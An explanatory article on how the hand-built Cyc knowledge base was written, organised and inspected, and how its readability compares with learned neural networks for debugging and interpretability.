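# Inspecting and debugging a large hand-built knowledge base: Cyc and the comparison with learned systems

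## What a hand-built knowledge base contains and what it means to inspect one

A knowledge base is a store of sentences in a formal language that a reasoning program treats as true. In a hand-built one, people write the sentences and enter them one at a time. Because a person wrote each sentence, another person can read it, so people often present such systems as the opposite of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that nobody wrote. This contrast leaves open whether reading the sentences helps someone understand or repair the system. Cyc is a natural test case because it is the largest knowledge base written by hand.

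Cyc is a knowledge base of everyday common sense, together with the software that reasons over it. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began it with Mary Shepherd in 1984 at the research consortium MCC, and the company Cycorp later took it over. According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), by November 1995 the staff had entered about a million assertions by hand, using some 100,000 basic concepts. An assertion is one sentence in the knowledge base, either a fact or a rule. *Applying Cyc* (Siegel, Matthews and colleagues, 2004) counted almost 2 million assertions on more than 135,000 concepts, and *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) gave more than 2.2 million on 250,000 terms. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) gives more than 25 million. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million, which took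 $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

All of these counts except Liu's come from the people who built Cyc, and they do not all measure the same thing. The 1995 figure, for example, leaves out millions of further assertions that the system had derived and stored. Lenat called the exact number a red herring. Cyc then covered about a thousand occupations. The staff wrote one general assertion that occupations do not usually overlap, plus a thousand like "surgeons are doctors", when they could have written a million like "surgeons are rarely masons". So a small number of assertions can represent a great deal of content. Someone inspecting the knowledge base has fewer sentences to read, but each has more consequences that are not written out.

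Cyc's builders mostly wrote down things too obvious for an encyclopedia. Lenat's examples include that nobody eats while asleep, that a person's nose is normally in plain view but the heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Outsiders could read part of the collection through OpenCyc, a free subset that in 2006 held 306,000 assertions, mostly definitions and classifications. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) describes NextKB, a separate knowledge base at Northwestern University that incorporates OpenCyc.

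### The knowledge base and the inference engine

A second component, a program called the inference engine, derives answers from the assertions. Lenat reported that his team separated the two "both conceptually and in code", so that people can work on either one without changing the other, for example by adding a sentence about horses or speeding up the program.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give a worked example of the engine's job. A person sees her daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Six commonsense sentences are available:

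- People love their children.
- When you find out that someone you love has accomplished something significant, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- If you see an event, you know who acted and what they did.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.

In the textbook form of the derivation, the engine starts by assuming the opposite of the conclusion, that the person is not smiling. It then combines sentences two at a time. "A daughter is one of a person's children" and "people love their children" yield "people love their daughters". Combining that with the description of the scene yields "this person loves this girl". After about six more steps the engine reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes. The assertions and steps behind an answer are called its justification, and a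 user who asks "why?" sees them in somewhat stilted English. Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof, because people do not always love their children or smile when happy.

Derivations of this kind are slow over millions of assertions, so the engine relies mostly on its heuristic modules, each of which handles one pattern of question quickly. Siegel and colleagues mention hundreds of them in 2004, and Cycorp more than 1,100 in 2021. One of the simplest handles chains of classification. About a dozen links lead from "dog" up through "canine", "mammal" and "animal" to "thing that is at least partly tangible". If the system computes in advance everything that such chains connect, the engine can determine in one step whether dogs are tangible. To make this possible, Cyc keeps each assertion in at least two forms, the logical sentence that people read and an equivalent data structure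 that the modules use.

### Reading an assertion

Cyc's staff write assertions in CycL, a logical language. Its basic words are constants, which stand for things, kinds of thing and relations: `Snoopy` names a particular dog, `Dog` the collection of all dogs. The readable name of such a symbol is its label. Staff can rename a constant, but the underlying object keeps a permanent 128-bit identifier. A fact is a relation followed by the things it relates, and two relations do an enormous share of the work. Matuszek and colleagues print these examples of them:

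```
(isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)
(genls HelicopterLanding Event)
```

The `isa` assertion means "the burning of the papal bull was a social gathering", and comes from a description of Martin Luther's bonfire of 1520. `isa` states that an individual thing, here one event, belongs to a class. The `genls` assertion means "every helicopter landing is an event". `genls` states that one class is a subclass of another, so the engine can infer that any particular helicopter landing is also an event.

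Mixing the two up leads to false conclusions. `Event` is a collection, so it is a member of the class `Collection`. If somebody wrote that fact with `genls`, it would imply that every particular event is also a collection, which is false.

Rules have an "if" part and a "then" part. This one comes from Cycorp's *Glossary*:

```
(implies
  (isa ?BIRD FlightlessBird)
  (behaviorIncapable ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings doneBy))
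```

In English, the rule means that if something is a flightless bird, it cannot fly by flapping its wings. The word with the question mark is a variable, and the rule applies to anything the engine can substitute for it.

Some assertions restrict how the vocabulary can be used. The relation `biologicalMother`, for instance, requires an animal as its first argument and a female animal as its second. The system checks new sentences against such restrictions and rejects the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number".

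Other assertions hold comments in ordinary English for human readers. According to the comment on `SocialGathering`, people waiting for a lift are not normally a social gathering, since nobody expects them to talk to each other. None of the formal assertions that Matuszek and colleagues print for the concept expresses this point, though they print only a selection and the rest of the knowledge base may well cover it. A reader who reads the comment along with the logic can easily assume that the system represents more than the logic contains.

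*The Cyc Knowledge Base*, an older account of the system, describes "a sea of assertions", in which no assertion is more about one of its terms than about another. Dogs and social gatherings don't have their own entries as they would in an encyclopedia, and a rule that is relevant to platypuses does not have to contain the word "platypus".

### Defaults and microtheories

Cyc contains the assertion "Dogs have four legs" and also represents three-legged dogs. These don't conflict because the assertion is a default, a rule that holds unless something more specific overrides it. The exception may cover a whole class (birds fly, but penguins do not) or a single animal. Cycorp distinguishes "default true" assertions from "monotonically true" ones, which hold without exception. The staff's browsing tool marks default assertions with a yellow ball and monotonic ones with a white ball. Nearly everything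 outside matters of definition is a default. The knowledge engineers who write and revise assertions, whom Cycorp calls ontologists, found early on that they had little choice but to express common-sense knowledge this way.

Every assertion also belongs to a microtheory, a named context in which a group of assertions holds. Cycorp's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of Bart Simpson, who is a male fourth-grader in the context for *The Simpsons* and a cartoon character in the context for real-world data. Cyc's designers require assertions within one context to be consistent with each other but allow different contexts to disagree.

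A narrow context can inherit from broader ones, so the engine can use their assertions when it answers a question posed in the narrow context. Someone writing a rule about weddings, for example, does not have to restate that people have bodies.

To interpret a Cyc assertion correctly, a reader needs to know the sentence itself, whether it allows exceptions, and which context it belongs to. For sentences that a person or an application entered directly, Cyc also records who entered them and when.

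### A miniature example

The following knowledge base is invented. It has three contexts and nine assertions, and none of them comes from Cyc.

**Base context**

1. Every platypus is a mammal.
2. Mammals, by default, do not lay eggs.
3. Platypuses lay eggs. (This overrides 2.)
4. Hens lay eggs.

**Poultry-farm context**

5. Animals that lay eggs have feathers.
6. Keepers feed grain to animals with feathers.

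**Zoo context**

7. Pat is a platypus.
8. Henny is a hen.
9. The zoo context can use everything in the poultry-farm context.

Both narrower contexts inherit from the base context. Assertion 1 is a subclass link, 2 is a default, 3 is an exception to it, and 7 and 8 are class memberships. Assertion 9 relates two contexts, giving the zoo access to the farm's rules. Anyone can read the list in under a minute, and each line would look sensible to someone thinking about the place it describes.

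### Four things an inspector might want to do

"Inspecting" and "debugging" cover at least four different tasks.

The first is prediction, which means working out from the assertions, before running the system, what it will conclude. In the miniature, if someone asked what the keepers feed Pat, the inspector would have to answer from the nine lines alone.

Tracing starts when the system gives a bad answer or fails to give an answer it should have given. The inspector looks for the assertion, the missing assertion or the step in the engine that is responsible.

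A third task is to find errors that nobody knows about yet, without a bad answer to start from. The inspector searches the whole knowledge base, possibly millions of sentences, for those that are false, misplaced or liable to produce wrong conclusions when combined with others.

The last is correction. Deleting or rewriting a sentence is easy, but it is hard to remove the bad answer without also losing the good answers that depended on the same sentence.

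Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another. A justification helps with tracing because it lists the assertions behind a particular answer, but it doesn't help find a false sentence that has not been used to answer any question. Someone may also understand each of the nine lines above and still predict badly, because prediction requires combining them as the engine would.

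A learned network has no such list for an inspector to start from. Its behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and Lenat and Marcus place large language models at the extreme of AI design where "essentially neither knowledge nor reasoning is explicit". An inspector can attempt the same four tasks on such a network, but must first work out what in it, if anything, represents a platypus or an egg.

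## How Cyc's staff wrote and organised its knowledge

In 1985 Lenat and two colleagues at MCC, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd, published their plan for Cyc. They wanted to fix a weakness of the expert systems of the time, which applied hand-written rules to one narrow specialism. These programs often did well inside their specialism but broke down just outside it. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a later account from inside Cycorp, repeats two examples. One program approved a car loan for an applicant who gave his age as 18 and said he had held the same job for twenty years. A skin-disease program diagnosed measles in a 1969 Chevrolet from a user's answers about its reddish-brown spots.

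The planners blamed missing common sense and illustrated the problem with a medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has x. People understand the rule because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the program, the terms are arbitrary symbols, so the planners rewrote the rule to show this: if the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C).

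Their remedy was to connect every term to a general model of the world. Once an engineer has entered the interview question as a kind of querying, and querying as a kind of communicating, the program can look up what communication and memory normally require. It can then turn each requirement into an exception to the medical rule, so the doctor who wrote the rule does not have to anticipate that the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or preferred not to tell the truth.

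### From an encyclopedia article to what its reader already knows

The team used a one-volume desk encyclopedia to identify knowledge that its writers had left unsaid. They planned to work through about 400 of its 30,000 articles, and chose articles that were as different in kind as possible. They counted the articles on lions and tigers as the same kind, but those on cheese and cheesemaking as different kinds.

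For each article the engineer followed a loop of five steps. The first article they tried was a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel.

1. Encode what the article states. It describes coke as hard, but coke is hard next to coal and soft next to diamond. The team settled on "hard compared with other solid fuels".
2. Move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds. Coke contains traces of miscellaneous elements, but so do most real mixtures, so this fact probably belonged with mixtures.
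3. Write down what a reader must already know to understand each fact. If you split a piece of coke, each half is still a piece of coke. People run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients.
4. Write down what a reader must know to get from each sentence to the next.
5. Collect questions that someone who had read the article could answer. If the system gets one wrong, add the missing fact or reasoning method.

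The engineers then repeated steps 2 and 3 on the new facts. In principle this process could go on forever, since each piece of common sense depends on others. According to the planners, it ended fairly quickly with primitive facts about human motives, economics and everyday physics.

The coke article was no use for step 4, because its sentences could come in any order. The team took a better example from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. He would have heard because the doings of famous people are widely known, especially to their rivals, whereas he would probably never have learned of the death of Napoleon's barber. To explain why people pass such news along, the team also had to enter a tree of human goals, with self-preservation near the top and curiosity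 below it.

Most of this material came from introspection, which the planners assumed was adequate as long as people worked sentence by sentence. An inspector therefore has no document to check a typical commonsense assertion against, and can only ask whether it also seems obvious to someone else.

In a second phase, between 1988 and 1993, ten to fifty lightly trained people would encode the other 99 percent of the articles by copying a similar entry and changing what differed. Someone entering Britannia metal, for example, would start from a copy of the pewter entry. The planners expected this to go quickly because most of the common sense would already be encoded. In autumn 1985 an average article still required dozens of new commonsense concepts, and they guessed that the figure would eventually fall to about one new concept per ten articles. They wrote that if it did not fall, they might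 have to organise the knowledge differently.

Ten years later, Lenat reported that the daily work had changed and consisted almost entirely of building contexts for particular situations, such as a wedding, a camping trip or shopping in a supermarket. He wrote that Cyc was reaching closure but gave no figure for how often new concepts were still needed, so the planners' prediction is hard to check.

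### Why frames gave way to logic

At first the staff stored knowledge in frames. A frame is a kind of form about one thing, with named blanks called slots. Part of the 1985 frame for coke looked like this:

```
Coke
  basicKindOf: SolidFuelSubstances
  color: Gray
  usedAsInputTo: Smelting
  createdAsResidueIn: Coking
  myCreator: Shepherd
```

A slot connects the subject of the frame to a value, which works well enough for "coke is gray" but is awkward for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things. Lenat's other awkward cases include sentences about beliefs and wishes, sentences with "every" and "someone", and sentences about other sentences.

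Even a simple English sentence could require several slots. The team found six readings of "Grebes have small wings" and defined a separate slot for each. The wings might be short in absolute length, for instance, or short compared with those of most aquatic birds. The encyclopedia's writer meant that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than those of other aquatic birds.

Cyc's staff eventually moved to predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and extended it into CycL, which could also handle beliefs, contexts and sentences about sentences. An assertion no longer had to belong to the form for one particular thing, so the knowledge base became the "sea of assertions" described earlier.

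After the change, a reader could no longer find what the staff had written about coke in a single frame. But frames had never been self-contained. When the engineers generalised the frame for irrigation, they moved nearly everything in it up to the frame for transporting, leaving only the vehicles (pipes and ditches) and the energy sources (pumps, gravity and capillary action).

### Why numbers gave way to arguments

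Each assertion originally carried a certainty factor, a number for how confident the system should be in it. Engineers seldom knew the real probability, only that it was high, so they made numbers up. This was a problem because any two numbers can be compared, so an engineer who chose a number for one rule was also ranking it against every other rule in the knowledge base, including colleagues' rules she had never read.

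In a hypothetical case, one engineer gives "you can see people's noses" a certainty of 0.98. Another, who is working on hospitals, gives "masks hide the nose" 0.97. Asked about a masked surgeon, the system follows the rule with the higher number and concludes that his nose is visible. The second engineer notices and raises her rule to 0.985, which corrects the answer. But a third engineer had entered "transparent masks do not hide the nose" at 0.983. That rule used to override the hospital rule and now loses to it, so the system wrongly concludes that transparent masks hide the nose, which none of the engineers intended.

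Lenat reported that builders of expert systems adjusted the fourth and fifth decimal places of the numbers attached to their rules so that one rule would slightly override another. He considered this unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's staff stopped using such numbers except where they had real statistics. Most assertions became true by default, and an engineer who wanted to rank two of them wrote a further assertion, "A is less likely than B". This is clearly better for anyone inspecting the system, because they can read and dispute that assertion, while the reason for choosing 0.985 over 0.98 is not recorded anywhere.

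The inference engine then needed another way to handle conflicting defaults. It collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. Under one rule, an argument that holds without exception beats one that holds by default, other things being equal. Panton and colleagues list three truth values besides default true and monotonically true: unknown, default false and monotonically false. Information from a person or a derivation by the engine may override a default, so the truth value that a reader sees next to it is provisional.

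### Why one pool became many microtheories

In the early years, the staff removed as much context as they could from each assertion and put all the assertions into one pool. As the pool grew, assertions began to contradict each other even though nobody had made a mistake. Panton and colleagues compare this to a father who tells his child that Dracula is a vampire and then that vampires don't exist.

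Cyc's designers concluded that nobody could keep millions of assertions consistent, so they divided the assertions into microtheories, an approach that team member R. V. Guha extended in his thesis. Dividing them this way also let the designers stop looking for a single correct theory of subjects such as time. They wrote several models of time, each in its own microtheory, that together covered the common cases.

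Microtheories also reduce how much engineers have to write. For example, the engineer who wrote "fluorine is a gas" in the context `NormalPhysicalConditionsMt` did not have to mention temperature or pressure, because the context assumes that both are in the normal range for the Earth's surface.

Leaving assumptions unstated can mislead someone who uses the sentence in another context. "You can see people's noses" depends on there being enough light, so it is false in a context of total darkness. Lenat explains that when an assertion moves from one context to another, the assumptions that the two contexts do not share have to move with it. He compared the contexts to the plates in a suit of armour, each small and solid, which meet at a few individually made joints. Someone looking for errors may therefore find that each context is sound but the connection between two of them is faulty.

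### Adding a term

In the 1985 procedure, an engineer who needs the concept of a patient starts at the most general concept, `Anything`, and works down to where it belongs, among those who receive services. She points to the concept if it is already there and creates it there if it is missing, so the search also checks for duplicates.

She then copies a neighbouring entry, `Students`, which includes the facts that its members are people and receive a service. She changes the service to medical care and adds that the typical patient has a health problem. Copying saves typing and keeps usage consistent, because the new entry uses each slot the same way its neighbour does.

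This works only if the engineer looks where a colleague would have put the concept. The planners expected the search to become harder as the knowledge base grew and hoped that better graphics would help. They talked of "helicoptering" around knowledge space, and were adding a helmet-mounted display and finger-position sensors.

Other habits kept the vocabulary small. Engineers were supposed to create a concept only if they could say something about it that did not follow from its parts, which ruled out concepts such as "one-legged sushi-loving programmer". CycL also lets engineers build names out of existing ones. For example, `(LiquidFn Nitrogen)` means liquid nitrogen, so nobody has to invent a new constant for it, and two people are less likely to invent different constants for the same thing.

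The planners also wanted the system to enforce a shared meaning for each slot. For instance, anything an engineer listed as an example of a concept had to satisfy the concept's definition. Checks like this catch sentences that break the rules of the vocabulary, but not false sentences that follow them.

### One general rule in place of many facts

Engineers looked for signs that a fact belonged at a more general level, such as having typed it in several entries or needing a long formal expression for a short English phrase. For example, once the work on irrigation had put general facts about transporting in place, the team could quickly add evaporation, the formation of rain clouds and rain, since each needed only its own starting point, destination, energy source and a few other details.

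By 1995 Lenat was defending this preference on grounds of speed. His team did not try to maximise or minimise the number of assertions, and did not worry about occasional redundancy. The habit makes some errors harder to find. If an engineer writes a mistaken rule about transporting, the mistake also applies to irrigation and rain, but an inspector who reads only the entry for rain will not see it.

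Cycorp leaves some data, such as share prices, in outside databases because it changes too fast to be worth copying into the knowledge base. Cycorp writes assertions describing what each database column means, and the engine combines these with the data when it answers a question. A person who reads only the assertions will see that a column contains office telephone numbers, for example, but won't see the numbers.

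### Authors, dates and the view on the screen

The staff recorded authorship from the beginning. The 1985 frame for patients lists Shepherd as its creator, in March, and Lenat as its last editor, in September. This record covered the whole frame, which might contain a dozen facts. The staff later recorded an author and date for each sentence, which is much more useful to someone who wants to know whom to ask about a particular rule.

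In 1985 an engineer worked with two windows. One displayed a single frame in full for editing, and the other showed a clickable network of nearby concepts. By 2006 Cycorp also had Fact Sheets, which gather the information about one person, paper or event and present it in editable English. A Fact Sheet records the document a fact came from and who interpreted that document. A green light next to an assertion means only that the system has found no conflict between it and the rest of what is displayed, so the light can be green even when the source document is wrong.

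Cycorp's software uses templates to turn assertions into English, which is convenient but not quite equivalent to the CycL. It can produce a short version that may be ambiguous or a precise one that may be stilted. For example, it renders `(hasDiet Termite Wood)` as "Termites typically eat wood", where "typically" comes from the template. An engineer who wants to know exactly what the engine will use has to read the CycL.

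### Entry by people with little training

Training people to write CycL is expensive, and by the early 2000s Cycorp had concluded that comprehensive common sense would take far more than the roughly 2 million assertions it had. *Knowledge Begets Knowledge*, a 2005 symposium paper by Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues, described tools for people with little or no training. These tools worked much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

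Knowledge entry worked best for simple facts about individual things. The Factivore, a program for entering such facts, displays a form in English about something like a restaurant. The user fills in the blanks, and the program produces the CycL using an engineer's earlier decisions about how to translate each blank. Lightly trained specialists, some of them volunteers, used it to enter half a million assertions about terrorist attacks at an average of 96 an hour. The paper reports that the work on terrorism produced "many incorrect assertions" but doesn't say how many, so the hourly rate overstates what Cycorp gained.

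Cyc could reject some mistaken entries. If someone entered Michael Witbrock as a piece of lawn furniture, an existing assertion that no animal is a manufactured product would block the entry. Cyc could also treat some entries as suspicious. It already contained most of the world's countries, so a report of an attack in a country it didn't recognise probably contained a typing or parsing error, whereas an unrecognised person was more likely to be someone not yet in the knowledge base.

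Volunteers found statements about whole classes harder, such as "croissants contain flour", because they confused croissants in general with a particular croissant. Cycorp therefore built the Predicate Populator, which collects likely words from web pages and asks the user only to accept or reject them. In an hour, users reviewed 609 suggestions. They accepted 414 as true, skipped 167, and judged that the software should never have offered the other 28.

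Specialists can slip here as well. The paper prints this as the full logical form of "Cafés sell coffee":

```
(thereExists ?X
  (implies
    (isa ?Y Cafe-Org)
    (sellsProduct ?Y Coffee-Hot)))
```

The first line introduces `?X`, which never appears again, so the line has no effect. This is probably a slip in the paper rather than in the knowledge base. Still, several experts signed the paper, and a reader who knows what the sentence is supposed to mean can easily miss the unused `?X`.

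Rules were the hardest kind of knowledge to write. In an earlier project for DARPA, the American defence research agency, human experts had produced about three an hour, and tools to help untrained people write them had mostly failed. Witbrock and colleagues tried using a machine-learning program to propose rules from facts already in Cyc. It generated about 300 from ten relations, and in early trials a reviewer could judge about twenty an hour. Of these, 7.5 percent were correct as they stood and another 35 percent needed only minor editing. That is eight or nine usable rules an hour, nearly three times the experts' rate, not counting editing time and assuming the reviewers were right.

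Cycorp's engineers had been writing and judging rules for twenty years, but their standards for a good rule were largely implicit, and the team had to come up with a definition before reviewers would give consistent answers. They decided that a good rule is at the right level of generality and predicts new cases correctly. Reviewers also found rules hard to understand in the abstract, and asked for a concrete example whenever the tool offered one. This may be the paper's most significant result on whether people can inspect a knowledge base by reading it, because even reviewers whose whole task was to judge one rule at a time needed more than the rule's text.

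In 2005, Cycorp had not yet opened these tools to large numbers of volunteers. Witbrock and colleagues thought volunteers would be most useful for entering and checking simple facts, and acknowledged that amateurs might never be good at reviewing rules.

### Cost, and Cycorp since Lenat's death

The 1985 plan estimated that the second phase would take about 150 person-years, assuming each person encoded one paragraph a day. This estimate left out the slower work that the researchers would do themselves. Lenat reported in 1995 that a person-century had gone into the project. The million assertions entered by then work out to 10,000 per person-year, or about forty per working day. The person-century includes the time people spent redesigning the language and building the software.

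The later totals cited above were 2,000 person-years and $200 million for about 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 an assertion. That average combines facts, which a volunteer with a form can add in under a minute, with rules, which may each take an expert twenty minutes but may also replace a great many facts.

Cyc's founders meant hand entry to be only the first stage. According to Panton and colleagues, they imagined a series of ten-year efforts, each taking two to ten person-centuries. People would first write the common sense, then the system would learn to understand ordinary language, and finally it would make discoveries of its own. In 1995 Lenat expected the shift to learning from text to begin around then. By 2025 there was no public sign that Cyc had taken over from people in extending its common sense.

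Lenat died in 2023. Military and intelligence agencies probably supplied about half of Cycorp's funding before 2010, but since 2016 the company has relied on commercial work. Around 2015 it withdrew most of its public information about Cyc, so outsiders know much more about how its staff worked in the first two decades than about how they work now.

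## The view that hand-written knowledge is open to inspection

Lenat made his fullest case for inspectable AI in a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks. The paper begins with a physician who received an unexpected answer from ChatGPT and asked for its source. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*, although the journal and the researchers' names were real.

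Lenat and Marcus argue that people should not rely on such a system where mistakes have serious consequences. They list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy AI would need, and several of them in effect require that people can inspect and correct the system.

### Which requirements concern inspection

The first requirement is explanation. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should get more and more basic reasons, until the system reaches something it takes as given. Every fact or rule of thumb along the way should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that people rarely hold each other to this standard, except in science and in serious decisions, such as those about health or money.

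They also require the system to revise its beliefs when new information arrives, and sometimes to tell people that it is withdrawing an earlier answer. It should keep track of where its knowledge came from and be able to explain why its beliefs have changed since yesterday. Everyone the system affects should be able to inspect the ethical principles it follows.

They say Cyc has engineering solutions for all sixteen requirements, but they discuss only some of them. They report that the inference engine explains each answer with a complete trace of every argument for or against it, including the source of each fact and rule. They call provenance and explicit justification "the superpower of machine reasoning". Before entering an assertion, staff check by hand that it is true by default, general enough and in the right context. A software tool also shows them anything already in Cyc that seems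 to contradict it. Staff welcome these conflicts, which often mean that the two assertions belong in different contexts, such as different years.

Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc handles conflicting defaults. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque at home, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language and ranks the one for Basque higher, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific. If that rule is wrong, someone who knows the city can see from the arguments which sentence to dispute. The view that hand-written knowledge is open to inspection is most convincing in cases like this. They do not explain how Cyc would notify people of a withdrawn answer, or what ethical principles it contains.

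### Why Lenat cared about explanations

Lenat gave a more personal reason in *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. In the early 1980s, doctors diagnosed his baby daughter with meningitis and proposed frightening procedures, but he and his wife could not get them to explain why. A Stanford colleague, Ted Shortliffe, had built MYCIN, a rule-based program for diagnosing blood infections. They entered her case, and the program produced the same diagnosis and treatment as the doctors, but also showed the steps in its reasoning. Lenat contrasted this with a machine-learning system that recommends an operation and can justify it only with a number, such as 0.83, or the same number to another decimal place if asked for more detail.

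The story shows how much an explanation can matter to someone who has to act on an answer. It is weaker evidence about debugging, because MYCIN explained its own reasoning, which was not necessarily the doctors', and nobody had to find or fix a mistake.

Lenat's other example is a project for the US National Institutes of Health with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had databases of patients' mutations and diseases, but many correlations between the two were spurious. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each correlation. One chain led from a mutation to an altered protein, then to a reaction that raised the patient's level of active vitamin D, and several steps later to early osteoporosis.

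Lenat told Fridman that nobody should trust such a twenty-step chain any more than the original correlation. But he added that if Cyc cannot find any chain, the correlation is probably noise, and that a chain yields predictions researchers can check, such as whether the patients had raised vitamin D. If they did not, that counts strongly against the chain.

This is a better argument for justifications than the MYCIN story, because the researchers could check a step against data from outside Cyc without understanding the rest of the knowledge base. Lenat said the method narrowed the correlations to a very small percentage, but he did not say how many of those later proved correct.

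### The argument in steps

Neither the paper nor the interview sets out the case for inspection as a single argument, but the claims fit together like this:

1. People wrote every assertion, so people can read every assertion.
2. Each sense of a word has its own symbol, so a reader can tell what an assertion means.
3. Every answer comes with a justification that lists the assertions and steps behind it.
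4. Each assertion has a recorded source.
5. Therefore, someone who gets a bad answer can trace it to a faulty sentence and repair it.

The four premises are factual claims that anyone with access to Cyc could test. The conclusion is about what people can do with the system, so testing it would require giving people bad answers with known causes and seeing whether they find and fix each cause while leaving the other answers intact.

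The claim that people wrote every assertion is too strong. Cyc stores conclusions that it has derived, and Witbrock and colleagues used a machine-learning program to propose rules for people to review. It may well be true that a person wrote or approved every assertion that did not come from Cyc's inference engine. An auditor could check this by drawing a random sample and looking up how each assertion was added. The argument does not depend heavily on who wrote an assertion, since a CycL sentence written by a program is just as readable, though there may be nobody to ask what it was supposed to mean.

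Lenat's evidence for separate symbols is that Cyc distinguishes about 75 kinds of "in". Coffee in a cup falls out if you turn the cup upside down, but sugar in the coffee stays there because it has dissolved. A person is in a jacket in yet another way. Cyc also has 50 or 60 concepts for kinds of love, and most of its terms have names made of three or four English words. These counts don't show whether readers can tell the symbols apart, which would require comparing how different people interpret and use them. Critics dispute this premise most, because they think the names mislead readers and there is too much to read.

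Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result at first amazed the Cyc team, who thought it might be nearly correct. They then noticed that it described the date as touching the object, that several relations had the wrong names or arguments, and that nothing in it stood for "you". So trained readers can find serious mistakes in a single sentence by reading it, even if familiar words make it look right at first.

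Testing the premise about justifications requires asking the engine many questions and comparing each justification with what the engine did. Even if they always match, the premise covers only the answers the engine gives. When the engine fails to find an answer, it has no chain of assertions to show.

Lenat described a tool that would help with some of these cases. An expert tells Cyc the correct answer to a question it got wrong. Cyc then offers several plausible statements, for example seven, any one of which would have led it to that answer if true. The expert picks the true one, without having to "tinker down at the level of logical assertions". Lenat said Cycorp was working on this at the time, and he gave no results. The tool would make repair easier mostly because the expert would not have to read the knowledge base, so its success would not be evidence that people can understand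 Cyc by reading it.

An auditor could count how many assertions have a recorded source, but how useful the source is depends on the assertion. A medical fact may come from a publication that a reader can look up. For common sense that came from introspection, such as "people love their children", the source is probably just an engineer's name and a date, which is not evidence that the assertion is true.

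The argument also doesn't cover bad answers that arise without a faulty sentence. Cyc's contexts need not agree with each other, so the engine can go wrong by combining sentences from two incompatible contexts, even though each sentence is correct in its own. Lenat told Fridman that small inconsistencies at the boundaries between contexts can add up to glaring ones twenty contexts away.

### Who is able to look

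Few people outside Cycorp have been able to test any of this. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) builds on Lenat and Marcus's list and, like them, criticizes language models as unreliable, but it objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. It suggests that Cyc's closed nature may explain why it has had so little influence on AI research.

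OpenCyc only partly solved this problem. Lenat told Fridman that Cycorp released it to show researchers what they were missing. OpenCyc connected terms such as "person", "night", "sleep" and "bed", but left out rules such as that people sleep at night, lying down, and don't like being woken. He expected researchers to ask for the rest, but many found the free part good enough. Cycorp did offer the entire knowledge base to research collaborators, but people who had only OpenCyc could inspect the classifications and not the rules, and the examples above depend mostly on the rules.

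### Using Cyc to read neural networks

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed paying Cycorp to make Cyc open source. He was not an expert on Cyc and knew it mostly from the Fridman interview, two online wikis and a dismissal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He agreed with Yudkowsky that Cyc would not lead to human-level AI, but wanted to use it for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. An interpretability tool has to connect patterns inside a network to something people can read, and he thought Cyc could provide the readable part.

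He saw two advantages over plain English. An English word may have dozens of meanings, whereas Cyc has a separate symbol for each. Researchers could also check how they had matched a network's internal patterns to Cyc's symbols, by testing whether the network was consistent with Cyc's assertions, such as that air can pass through a screen door. If it conflicted with Cyc about a whole subject, they would suspect that they had matched the patterns to the wrong symbols.

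The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that Cyc would probably add little to the commonsense knowledge that researchers could already extract from language models. He guessed that buying Cycorp would cost about $25 million, and thought the money would be better spent on existing models. Byrnes said he would welcome a readable knowledge base however it was made, but he did not see how an automatically generated one would have unambiguous labels. He had assumed that people would have to write hundreds of thousands of them, for concepts such as "friend" in the Quaker sense.

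Language models have improved much since then, which strengthens gwern's point about cost. Byrnes's point about labels is harder to settle. A label is only useful if it matches how the system uses the symbol, and a hand-written label may not.

By January 2026 Byrnes considered his original proposal badly outdated. He still wanted a large, open-source model of the world that people could read, but he had no special attachment to Cyc and was happy for machine learning to produce the model if that was better and cheaper. He rated the project's priority three stars out of five. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the developers of future AI would not use even an excellent version, or that it would be only marginally more useful than a mediocre one. His doubts were about the model's usefulness, and he still assumed that people would be able to read it.

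### World models that experts can audit

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. This requires a world model, a formal description of how the system's outputs affect the world. They want people to be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of this model, because the designers' assumptions may hold only some of the time. The model therefore has to represent where each part applies and how uncertain it is.

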